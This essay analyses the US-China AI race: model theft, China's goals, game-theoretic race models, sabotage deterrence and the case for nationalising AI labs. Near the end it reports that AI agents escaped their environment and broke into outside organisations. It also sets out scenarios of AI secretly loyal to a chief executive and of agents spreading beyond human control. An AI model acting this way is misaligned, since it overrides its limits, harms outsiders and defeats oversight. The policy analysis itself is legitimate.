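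Distillation is much more useful for following than for leading. A lab can learn only from models it has access to, and American labs use their newest models internally before releasing them. If those models speed up research at the companies that own them, Chinese labs will be learning from systems their rivals have already moved past. The Council on Foreign Relations thinks the gap may already be widening because American companies use AI to develop their next models.

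### Theft of model weights

Stealing a model's weights would close the gap faster than either of the other routes, because the thief would have a model exactly as good as the original, even if the developer had not released it.

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, defined five security levels according to the attackers each should stop.

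| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable states |
| SL5 | The same states' highest-priority operations |

China would surely make stealing something close to superintelligence a top priority, so only SL5 would be enough. The RAND researchers did not think SL5 was achievable in 2024, and expected labs to need help from national security agencies to reach it. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it said the new measures were not meant to stop sophisticated state hackers specifically targeting the company, which puts them at roughly SL3. Labs may have improved since then, but they publish too little about their defences for outsiders to check.

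China would still have fewer chips after stealing a model. If the model could do AI research, Chinese labs could run only a fraction as many copies of it as American labs could, and they would probably fall behind again as the Americans improved theirs. Stolen training methods would stay useful for longer than the weights of any one model, since they would also help Chinese labs build the next one. Theft would be most dangerous just before a lead became decisive, because the original developer would have little time to pull ahead again.

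### What does Beijing want?

A government that wants superintelligence as soon as possible would concentrate its chips in a few very large training runs, while one that wants AI in every factory, school and government office would spread them out and accept cheaper models. Chinese policy documents mostly describe the aim of widespread use. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets adoption targets for AI agents and AI-equipped devices of more than 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. At a meeting of the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, in April 2025, Xi Jinping called for AI development to be strongly oriented towards applications. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

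The Chinese government's behaviour mostly fits this. In 2025 its regulators discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20, a chip they could legally import and badly needed. The regulators evidently cared more at that point about self-sufficiency in chips than about a few months of progress. The government has also let the country's leading labs publish the weights of many of their best models, which helps AI to spread but would be a strange policy for a government that wanted a secret lead.

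Other evidence suggests that China is pursuing AGI. Its 2017 national AI plan set a goal of becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In April 2023, the Politburo called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or the vaguer "general-purpose AI". Beijing also has a state-backed research institute devoted to general AI. In the private sector, DeepSeek describes AGI as its goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that his company aimed for superintelligence.

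Policy documents are weak evidence in either direction. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research centre GovAI, argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Americans often mistake China's stated ambitions for achievements. A government also would not necessarily announce a project it wanted to keep secret. But large data centres are hard to conceal, and the ones outsiders can observe do not suggest a crash programme. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has computing power equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data centre in Tennessee, and Epoch projects that Horinger will grow to the equivalent of only 141,000 H100s by early 2028.

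Beijing's main priority for now seems to be getting AI widely used. That could change quickly if Chinese leaders came to believe that superintelligence was close and that the United States would use it against them. A sudden end to open-weight releases, or orders to move chips from many companies to one, would be signs of such a change.

### How the Chinese state directs its labs

Most Chinese labs are private companies, but the state has several ways to influence them.

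Chinese law requires companies to let the Communist Party organise inside them, and party rules call for a branch wherever at least three members work. A party committee in a private company gives the party information about the company and direct contact with its managers, but it doesn't usually run the business.

The state also buys small stakes with special rights, often called golden shares. In 2021 an investor linked to the internet regulator bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and got one of its three board seats. The stake carries almost no claim on profits, but its holder can learn of major decisions in advance and object to them.

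Companies must register a model with the authorities and pass a security assessment before they offer it to the Chinese public. The rules, in force since August 2023, also require a model's output to respect "core socialist values". CAISI found Kimi K2 Thinking highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. The registration requirement does not stop a company from training a more capable model for internal use.

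Finally, the state can restrict where researchers travel. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, and The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had handed over their passports. Such limits make it harder for foreign companies to hire these researchers and for trade secrets to leave the country.

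These powers let the party veto and monitor what the labs do more than direct their research day to day. But China's courts and legislature would not stop it from going further. If the party decided to merge the leading labs into a single project, their owners could do little to refuse.

Even a forced merger would not solve the shortage of chips. If 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents were about a third of China's compute at the end of 2025, the whole country had around 2 million. OpenAI was using about 1.7 million. A project that took every AI chip in China would therefore have had only slightly more compute than OpenAI, and would have had to shut down every other AI service in the country.

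### What could put China ahead?

People often cite talent, electricity and data as Chinese strengths. More than half of the world's top AI researchers earned their first degrees in China, and according to 80,000 Hours a growing number stay there to work. Qian replies that few of those who go to the United States leave. Of 100 Chinese-born researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese labs pay about an eighth of what American labs do, and their shortage of compute leaves researchers less free to try new ideas.

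China also generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and a lab needs chips to make use of power. Only about 1.1% of the text on the web is in Chinese, so labs in both countries train largely on the same Western material.

TIME notes that China's ready access to energy could be critical if its supply of chips grows, so timing matters. If superintelligence arrives before 2030, the United States will almost certainly still have far more compute. If it takes until the late 2030s, China may have better chipmaking machines, more memory and enough power to use them at a scale the United States would struggle to match, though forecasts that far ahead are much less reliable. Europe 2031 assumes that China's share of compute will rise only to about 15% by 2031.

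A war over Taiwan could also change which country is ahead, but its effect is harder to predict. It could cut the United States off from the factories that make most of its AI chips. But China depends on foreign chips for many other industries, and Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruption of the semiconductor supply as the United States. American labs would also keep the chips they already have, a much larger stock than Chinese labs have.

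A new training method could help China more. If someone found a way to reach superintelligence with a small fraction of today's compute, the American advantage in chips would matter much less. Chinese researchers also have a good record of getting strong results from limited hardware. But American labs could use the method too once they discovered or copied it, and they would have more chips to use it on.

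## Does racing to stay ahead reduce the danger?

A lead over China could reduce the danger if the United States used it to slow down at the riskiest moment. But racing to enlarge the lead brings that moment closer and gives rivals more reason to cut corners, steal or attack. American labs are already about six to nine months ahead. People disagree about whether Washington should push them to go faster, protect the lead they have, or try to agree on limits with Beijing.

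### The case for winning

Leopold Aschenbrenner makes the most detailed case for racing in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). He claims that superintelligence would be decisive in war, as far better technology was for the American-led coalition in the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, because AI might fit a century of military research into less than a decade.

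He also thinks China can compete. He expected it to make good enough chips in large numbers, build power stations faster than the United States, and steal American algorithms. Not all of this has held up. He predicted that the largest data centres would be short of power rather than chips, but in 2026 Chinese labs are most short of chips. His warning about theft still looks sound, since no American lab has shown that it can keep out a determined state.

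Aschenbrenner fears that a Chinese victory would lead to lock-in, and he doesn't believe a treaty could prevent it. Once both governments understood what superintelligence could do, each would know that a few months of secret work might put it ahead for good, and each would expect the other to be tempted.

He does take the risk of losing control of AI seriously. Developers might need to pause for six months at a critical point, or move much of their computing power to alignment, the work of making AI reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. He says a country could do this and stay ahead if its lead were two years, but not if it were two months. His proposed deal with America's adversaries would also commit them to safety rules, modeled on the agreements that limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

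Dario Amodei reaches a similar conclusion in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He proposes an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure the AI supply chain, scale up quickly and restrict its adversaries' access to chips. It would use its military superiority as a stick and the benefits of AI as a carrot, until even hostile governments were better off giving up the competition. *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that Amodei writes of "robust military superiority" rather than a decisive strategic advantage. His plan therefore depends on a weaker assumption, because a coalition could be militarily superior to China without being able to destroy China's nuclear weapons.

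Two other statements from 2024 gave the idea more prominence. In July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published *Who will control the future of AI?* in the Washington Post, with a subtitle stating that a democratic vision for AI must prevail over an authoritarian one. In November, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. This went well beyond existing policy, which *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) described as keeping a general technological lead over China.

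Aschenbrenner has since founded an investment firm focused on AGI, he says in a biography for an event at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024), so he now has a financial stake in his forecasts. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, finds those forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. Aschenbrenner expected Washington to tighten security as AI improved, but it has loosened some export controls instead.

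Amodei and Altman now talk more about slowing down. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei calls it "deeply unclear" whether humanity's institutions are mature enough for the power AI will bring. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he asked for outside evaluators inside the labs, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Altman said he agreed, according to the news agency ANI. In 2023, a year before his article in the Post, Altman had co-written a proposal for an international agency to regulate superintelligence, so this was not a complete change of mind.

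### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of how competition affects safety. In the model, *n* teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *m* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

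Enmity, *e*, is how much each team dislikes a rival's safe win. A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *d* raises its chance of winning by *d/m*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is *dse/m*. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely, at an expected cost of *d/n*. Teams keep lowering their safety until the gain no longer exceeds the cost, which happens at:

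*s* = *m*/(*ne*), or 1 if that comes to more than 1

Suppose two teams with *m* = 1 and *e* = 1 both start at 80% safety. If one cuts its safety by a percentage point, it gains 0.008 and loses 0.005, so it has a reason to cut. At 50% safety, the gain and the loss are both 0.005, so neither team has a reason to cut further, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If *e* is 0.5 instead, both teams choose complete safety and the chance of disaster is zero. With five teams and *e* = 1, safety falls to 20%, so the chance of disaster is 80%.

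These results change if the teams know more. The table shows the chance of disaster for *m* = 1, with the last two columns calculated from the paper's formulas for better-informed teams.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

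The race is more dangerous when teams know their own and their rivals' capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak will gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close risks losing its lead by being careful. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers were effectively ignorant of their own capabilities, since nobody knew how hard the problem was. Today's labs compare benchmark scores every few weeks, so they probably have a better idea of how capable they and their rivals are.

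When *m* is high, skill counts for more than risk-taking. With *m* = 2, two uninformed teams would choose complete safety even at *e* = 1. When *m* is close to zero, no team takes any precautions.

### What fear of the other side does

Anyone who says a Chinese victory would mean permanent tyranny is setting *e* close to 1 in this model. Amodei wrote that AI-powered authoritarianism "seems too terrible to contemplate". Some people might rather die than lose, which would put their *e* above 1, a case the paper doesn't model. In a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues, Hendrycks and his co-authors recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind.

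This way of talking probably increases hostility on the other side too. Katzke and Futerman note that Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991" gives China and Russia good reason to fear for their security. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and China's leaders are unlikely to want the conditions of that year made permanent.

The fear may still be justified. If a rival's success really would be as bad as a disaster, a team that chose a lower *e* would be making a mistake. But even bitter enemies can gain from an agreement in this model. With two uninformed teams, *m* = 1 and *e* = 1, each team's expected payoff from the race is 0.25. If both took full precautions, each would win half the time with no risk of disaster, so its expected payoff would double to 0.5.

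Neither team can get this result alone. If one took full precautions while the other stayed at 50%, the careful team would win only one race in eight, and the chance of disaster would fall from 50% to about 44%. So people who favour racing are right that restraint by one side achieves little when the teams are evenly matched.

In the model, teams can't attack each other, steal, share safety methods or withdraw. It assumes every team is equally hostile to every other, though American labs presumably mind each other's success less than China's. It counts a safe win as a full success even if the winner then abuses its power. It also assumes that safety work always slows a team down, whereas some of it makes AI more reliable and therefore more useful. Although its percentages are not forecasts, the model shows why hostility and close competition make people careless. Having fewer teams usually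 makes the race safer too, which is one argument for merging labs.

### Does a lead buy time for safety?

The model supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead allows more caution. When every team knows every capability, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose *e* = 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.2. If the leader chose 50% safety, the second team could win by choosing just under 30%, and it would, because it places no value on the leader's success. The leader can prevent this only by lowering its own safety to 20%. With a lead of 0.5, it could choose 50% safety, and if *e* were also 0.5, it could choose complete safety. Reducing hostility can therefore raise safety as much as enlarging the lead.

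The actual American lead is small by Aschenbrenner's standards, and a six-month pause would use up most or all of it. The United States could instead spread the delay out. Suppose American labs are 24 months from superintelligence at full speed and China is 30 months away. The American labs could work at 80% of full speed, spend the other fifth of their effort on safety, and still arrive at the same time as China.

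The way a country enlarges its lead also matters. The table compares two ways of adding six months to it.

| | US could finish in month | China could finish in month | Lead | Latest the US could finish without losing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 24 | 30 | 6 months | 30 |
| Slow China down | 24 | 36 | 12 months | 36 |
| Speed the US up | 18 | 30 | 12 months | 30 |

Better security and tighter export controls could slow China down and give the world six more months to prepare. Speeding up American labs produces the same lead but no extra time, because China could still finish in month 30.

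The best argument for speeding up is that the extra months would come later, when American researchers have a system close to superintelligence to study. They would have a year to study it instead of six months, and they might learn more from it than from today's models. But if they don't stop to study it, superintelligence arrives six months earlier with no gain in safety. China might also speed up, since its labs learn from American models and its government might respond to faster American progress with a bigger effort.

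The leader might well keep going. Aschenbrenner assumes that Washington would treat safety as an important goal, but Rendall and colleagues find that the Trump administration has shown little concern about alignment. The leader would also need to know how far ahead it is, which it wouldn't if China had secretly stolen its model. And a lab nine months ahead of China may be only weeks ahead of another American lab, and would lose its place if it paused alone.

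### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman accept the race's assumptions that the first country with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about their own survival. They argue that these assumptions make the race self-defeating.

If so, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence and would have reason to attack before the project was finished. It might use a cyberattack or a conventional strike on data centres and chip factories, rather than nuclear weapons, and hope to keep the war limited. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which countries that were behind regularly turned to military force.

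They see only three ways for the United States to avoid this danger. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then there would be nobody to race. The United States might try to hide its progress, but its data centres would be too big to conceal. Or China might believe it could still win, which means the race would be close and the Americans would have no time to spare for safety. Racing also gains the United States little if China can steal American research, and China has more reason to attack if it can't.

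The same assumptions also make a loss of control more likely. To gain a decisive advantage, a country would need AI that improved too fast for anyone else to keep up. Its own engineers would then have very little time to test the system or develop new ways to control it. If they lost control, the system could defeat any army, including their country's. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge of the system could threaten democracy at home.

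This is a strong argument against Aschenbrenner's version of the race. It is weaker against Amodei's, because rivals would have less reason to risk a war with a coalition whose advantage was not decisive. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, MIT physicist Max Tegmark rejects Amodei's version too, calling it fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests.

### Can the two sides trust each other?

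Supporters of racing often assume that countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would race whatever the other did. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma instead, in which each country would hold back if it expected the other to. The table shows their illustrative payoffs, with the American one first.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
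| **US races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

(Their own table has each 0 and 2 the other way round. That would make holding back the best choice whatever the other country did, which is not the situation their text describes.)

If China holds back with probability *p*, the expected American payoff is 10*p* for holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) for racing. Holding back is better if *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman say an agreement could work even if inspectors might miss some cheating.

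The threshold depends heavily on the payoff for racing alone. If that payoff were 9 instead of 2, the United States would need to be more than 50% confident that China wouldn't race. If it were above 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman set this payoff low because they assume that governments mainly want to survive. A government that wanted to dominate others, or was sure it could control its AI, would place a much higher value on being the only one with superintelligence. The Trump administration has said it wants "global AI dominance", so the assumption may not fit the United States.

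Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a government that only wants to survive would build superintelligence. The government sees a 10% chance of losing control if it goes ahead, and a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if it doesn't. If it considers both outcomes equally bad, it goes ahead. It would hold off if inspections could bring the chance of China building superintelligence below 10%.

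Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about inspections, because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres and would look different from ordinary commercial AI. That difference is now doubtful, because the companies that sell AI products are also trying to build superintelligence, and they use the same kinds of chips and data centres for both. The companies have also begun to spread training over several sites. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that this would make control harder, as would algorithms that needed less computing power. An agreement would probably have to limit commercial training too, and the companies would have much more to lose from that.

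### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and his co-authors are more hopeful about the threat of attack. They expect any bid for dominance to provoke sabotage, and they think this threat, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, would deter countries from trying.

Deterrence by sabotage is harder than nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power has to be able to retaliate after an attack, and a nuclear attack is easy to detect. A country that relies on sabotage has to notice a dangerous project before it succeeds, do lasting damage to it, and be willing to face the consequences.

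Noticing the project may be the hardest part. Satellites can find data centres but not better algorithms, and Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles. Doing lasting damage is also difficult. A cyberattack might ruin a training run, but the developers could restart from a saved copy. Bombing the data centres would do more harm but risk war with a nuclear power.

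Several critics doubt that the idea would work as proposed, including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney in their 2025 response, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute set out changes he thought the theory needed to meet the conditions for deterrence. Sabotage could delay a project, and the fear of it might discourage a government from openly announcing a race. But sabotage is unlikely to stop a determined government for long, especially one that can spread its work over many sites.

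A race could also lead to war without any sabotage. Rendall and colleagues worry that faster weapons would leave leaders less time to think, and that some states would let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system, which partly automated the launch decision, is a precedent. Because each side's AI is hard to measure, both might believe they would win a war. Even a mistaken fear that AI had made a disarming strike possible could lead a government to fire first in a crisis.

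### Is there a race at all?

In a trust dilemma, a country should race only if it expects its rival to. The evidence so far suggests that Beijing is more interested in spreading AI through its economy than in reaching superintelligence first. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *When the chips are down* (2026), which he wrote with three co-authors, examines the part technology companies play in that story.

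The companies have an obvious interest in the story, since it gives governments a reason to help them rather than regulate them. In August 2026, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, stressed the importance of speeding up American innovation and slowing the country's rivals. Rendall and colleagues compare the companies to earlier groups that had inside information and exaggerated foreign threats for their own benefit. The companies' interest is a reason to check what they say about China, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

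The story could also make itself true, by persuading Chinese leaders that they have to race too.

Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing safety research with China. No country benefits if a rival loses control of superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it knows about alignment. The United States did something similar during the Cold War, when it gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

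The stronger objection to sharing alignment methods with China is that some of them also make AI more useful and could help China catch up. Washington could deal with this by sharing methods for testing and containing AI first, and being more careful with methods that improve it. Alignment methods could also help a dictator keep control of his AI, but that is a reason to object only for people who think a dictator with superintelligence would be worse than superintelligence that nobody controls. In the race model, that means an *e* above 1.

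### What the two governments say now

The American government still talks as if it is in a race. The administration called its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. In September 2026, President Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", said the United States was leading China and would stay ahead, and rejected calls for a slowdown. But his administration has allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, which is hard to reconcile with racing. Rendall and colleagues conclude that the US has been inconsistent.

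Axios (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, also reported that after Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold regular discussions, with the next due by November. Washington called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese statement called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The incident channel could stop one government from mistaking the other's runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack, but it doesn't limit what either country may build.

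## Why take control away from private companies?

People who want to take control of advanced AI away from private companies make four arguments. The first is that a company with a large enough lead could overpower governments. The second is that, for security reasons, no government can leave so powerful a weapon to start-ups. The third is that companies would pay for little of the damage they might cause. The fourth is that decisions affecting everyone need public consent to be legitimate.

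The arguments about force and harm support regulation. The security argument supports giving governments authority over how labs guard and use their most capable systems, which doesn't require owning the labs. Only the legitimacy argument leads some writers to favor public ownership, and others who make that argument want public AI alongside private companies.

### Could a company overpower a government?

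In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) starts by observing that people increasingly need AI to protect them from AI. AI systems can now find so many weaknesses in important software that developers need AI to find and fix them in time. Cotra expects the same to happen with fraud, propaganda and drones, until every country's armed forces depend on AI for protection against everyone else's AI.

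This dependence is less dangerous while several companies have equally good AI. Cotra notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of each other for the last couple of years. But if AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months will mean a much larger difference in ability. The leading company's AI might then be so far ahead that no human institution or other AI could defend people against it, and they would have to rely on that same AI for protection.

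A company in this position could sell its AI to the police and the army, which would come to depend on it. If the AI were secretly loyal to the chief executive, Cotra says, it would be as if foreign double agents ran the whole US government. The company could instead keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the US military.

Cotra says all this depends on how fast AI improves. If research only doubled in speed, a company three months ahead would have a lead worth six months of progress at today's pace. American labs already lead Chinese ones by about that much, and it hasn't let them overpower anyone. So the argument holds only if research accelerates much more than that and the other companies stay behind long enough for the leader to act.

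A company also has weaknesses that a state doesn't. It has no territory or police, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips from other companies, which could cut them off. Building new weapons would take factories that officials might notice. A government that acts early could probably use these weaknesses to stop a company from building its own weapons. They would help less if AI that the government had already bought were secretly loyal to the company, because the company would need no factories and nobody would see anything unusual until it was too late.

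Cotra considers keeping several companies level with each other, but thinks this would be hard to arrange and would leave less time for safety work. She is more interested in two rules. One would make companies sell any model they use internally to any buyer. The other would make them train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls to stop anyone from secretly training them otherwise. A third party would have to check compliance with both.

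Cotra's rule on selling internal models has serious drawbacks. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from immediate public release because it considered the model too powerful. The rule would have forced it to sell Mythos or stop using it. Chinese labs could also learn from the newest American models sooner. The rule on obeying the law looks better, though it offers little protection against a government that writes bad laws. Neither rule requires public ownership, which wouldn't solve the problem anyway, because the officials who took over an AI company would gain the same power over everyone else.

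### Can a state leave superintelligence to start-ups?

The best-known case for a government project is *IV. The Project*, another chapter of Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. He says leaving a start-up to develop superintelligence would be like letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb. His main claim is a prediction that, whether or not anyone likes it, some form of government AGI project will be under way between late 2026 and 2028. He expects the leading labs to merge more or less voluntarily and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site.

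Aschenbrenner thinks security alone makes a government project necessary. If stealing model weights became the top priority of China's intelligence service, a private company probably couldn't prevent the theft. The government could vet researchers, monitor them constantly, make them work in classified facilities and guard the data centres. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab already. Outsiders can't check that claim, but RAND's researchers also expected labs to need help from national security agencies to keep out the most capable states.

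He also argues that superintelligence would be the most powerful military weapon, at least at first, and that democracies don't let private citizens command such weapons. A chief executive might be able to overthrow the government without his employees' help, because AI would have replaced most of them. Courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have long restrained the American military, but he says the labs' special governance structures collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He presumably means OpenAI, whose board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and had to take him back within days.

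Aschenbrenner also thinks ordinary regulation would be too slow. He imagines officials who must decide whether to delay training the next system by three months, based on unclear evidence that it may be unsafe. Then they learn that China has stolen the current model and is racing ahead. An agency that takes years to write safety standards couldn't make this decision. Amodei has a similar worry in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

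Some executives have made similar remarks. In March 2026, according to Futurism, Altman said it had long seemed to him that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", though he thought this unlikely on the current trajectory. Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026) reported that he also wrote that he was terrified by the thought of AI companies acting as if they were more powerful than the government. He was renegotiating OpenAI's contract terms with the Pentagon at the time, so he had a reason to sound deferential.

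Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI to governments and armies, warned an industry summit in March that companies would bring nationalization on themselves if they took away white-collar jobs and refused to help the military, Fortune (2026) reported. By June, he expected full nationalization within two years, according to The Next Web's *Palantir's Karp says Sanders will regret only asking for 50%* (2026). Karp may be right about how politicians will react, but that wouldn't show that nationalization is justified.

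The best reply to the security argument comes from Aschenbrenner's own plan. He expects something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing rather than literal nationalization. Boeing built the B-29 bomber for the military and later sold passenger jets to airlines, and it remained a private company throughout. A government could likewise set security rules for the labs, vet their staff and lend them intelligence officers without buying any shares. The rules are stricter for nuclear weapons, since companies may make the components but may never possess a finished bomb.

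Government control may also be less safe than Aschenbrenner suggests. If AI would let a chief executive seize power without his employees' help, it would also let a president do so without his officers' help, and Aschenbrenner gives no reason why the old checks would still work.

Aschenbrenner is also unsure that the government would be competent. When Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about atomic bombs in 1939, officials set up a committee that achieved little. The physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for a $6,000 grant. In 1941, the committee spent months ignoring a British report that a bomb was inevitable. But Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence built by start-ups would be worse.

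His argument about speed is harder to answer, because someone with access to secret intelligence may have to make decisions for all the labs within days. That person would need legal power to direct the labs in an emergency, which is more than most regulators have. Congress could grant that power over private companies.

### Who pays when something goes wrong?

Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. Suppose a lab worth $1 trillion is about to release a model with a 1% chance of causing $50 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $500 billion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is only $10 billion. If a delay would remove the risk but cost the company $50 billion in sales, it would prevent ten times that much expected damage but still leave the company $40 billion worse off on average.

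Competition makes the problem worse. If a rival would release a similar model anyway, a company that waited would lose its sales without removing the risk.

In 2026, outsiders who had not agreed to bear the risk suffered such harms on a small scale. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, the Anadolu Agency reported. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the lawmakers behind three state laws called such behaviour a "warning shot".

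On July 28, employees of the leading labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces the statement and gives a count of 1,224 signatures. The statement describes "each company—and country" as under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, went further and wrote that people must coordinate to slow the race if they are to survive.

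Companies benefit from saying this because it excuses them for not slowing down. It is also not completely true. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after the Hugging Face attack, without waiting for its rivals. But that pause was partial and followed a public embarrassment. A company would find it much harder to pause for long over a danger that hadn't yet hurt anyone.

Externalities are a standard reason to regulate. Shared safety rules keep careful labs from losing customers to careless ones, as long as the rules cover both. Making companies pay for damage would help too, but in the example above the company could never pay for more than a fiftieth of the harm. In some cases there might be nobody who could be made to pay. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, imagines AI agents that earn their own money, buy computing power and spread beyond human control. Because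 payment after the fact has these limits, the most important rules have to apply before a company trains or releases a model.

Public ownership would help less than it seems to. A government cares more than a company about harm to its own citizens, but it also gains from moving fast. Axios reports that about 40% of the American stock market is now tied to AI, and quotes the Treasury's view that the United States can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, warns that fear of falling behind could drive governments to accept catastrophic risks. A state-owned American lab would still impose risks on people in other countries, who can't vote in American elections.

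### Who gave the companies permission?

The argument from legitimacy applies even if a lab could build superintelligence safely and promised to use it well. Its executives would still make decisions that changed the lives of billions of people who had not chosen them and couldn't remove them. Customers could stop paying for the product, but everyone else would lack even that option.

Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, adds that the labs are too secretive. AI researchers say their work might kill everyone, while the companies hope to sell shares to the public, and Ackerman thinks outsiders can't tell whether the labs are building "an extinction machine" or committing fraud. He also attacks a draft bill backed by Anthropic that would let regulators block a model if it might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. He reads this as permission to harm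 up to 50, which is unfair because a threshold for blocking a release doesn't make smaller harms legal. But secrecy is a problem, and a government could deal with much of it by making companies disclose their tests and let inspectors in.

Karp claims that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalise" AI companies, but The Next Web's report of his remarks cites no opinion poll. A useful poll would have separate questions on whether the state should own the labs, regulate them or stop them from building superintelligence, because many people might want strict rules but not state ownership.

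In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue for government ownership, but only if the companies fail financially. They think this could happen because frontier models are expensive to train, lose their value within months, and compete with free models that are only a little worse. If investors give up on the two labs, Schneier and Sanders want the government to take them over and split each in two. The research side would become something like a national laboratory, overseen by Congress, and the computing side would become a utility with local or regional ownership and regulated prices. Researchers would earn civil service salaries, and the labs would aim to make AI useful rather than to build AGI.

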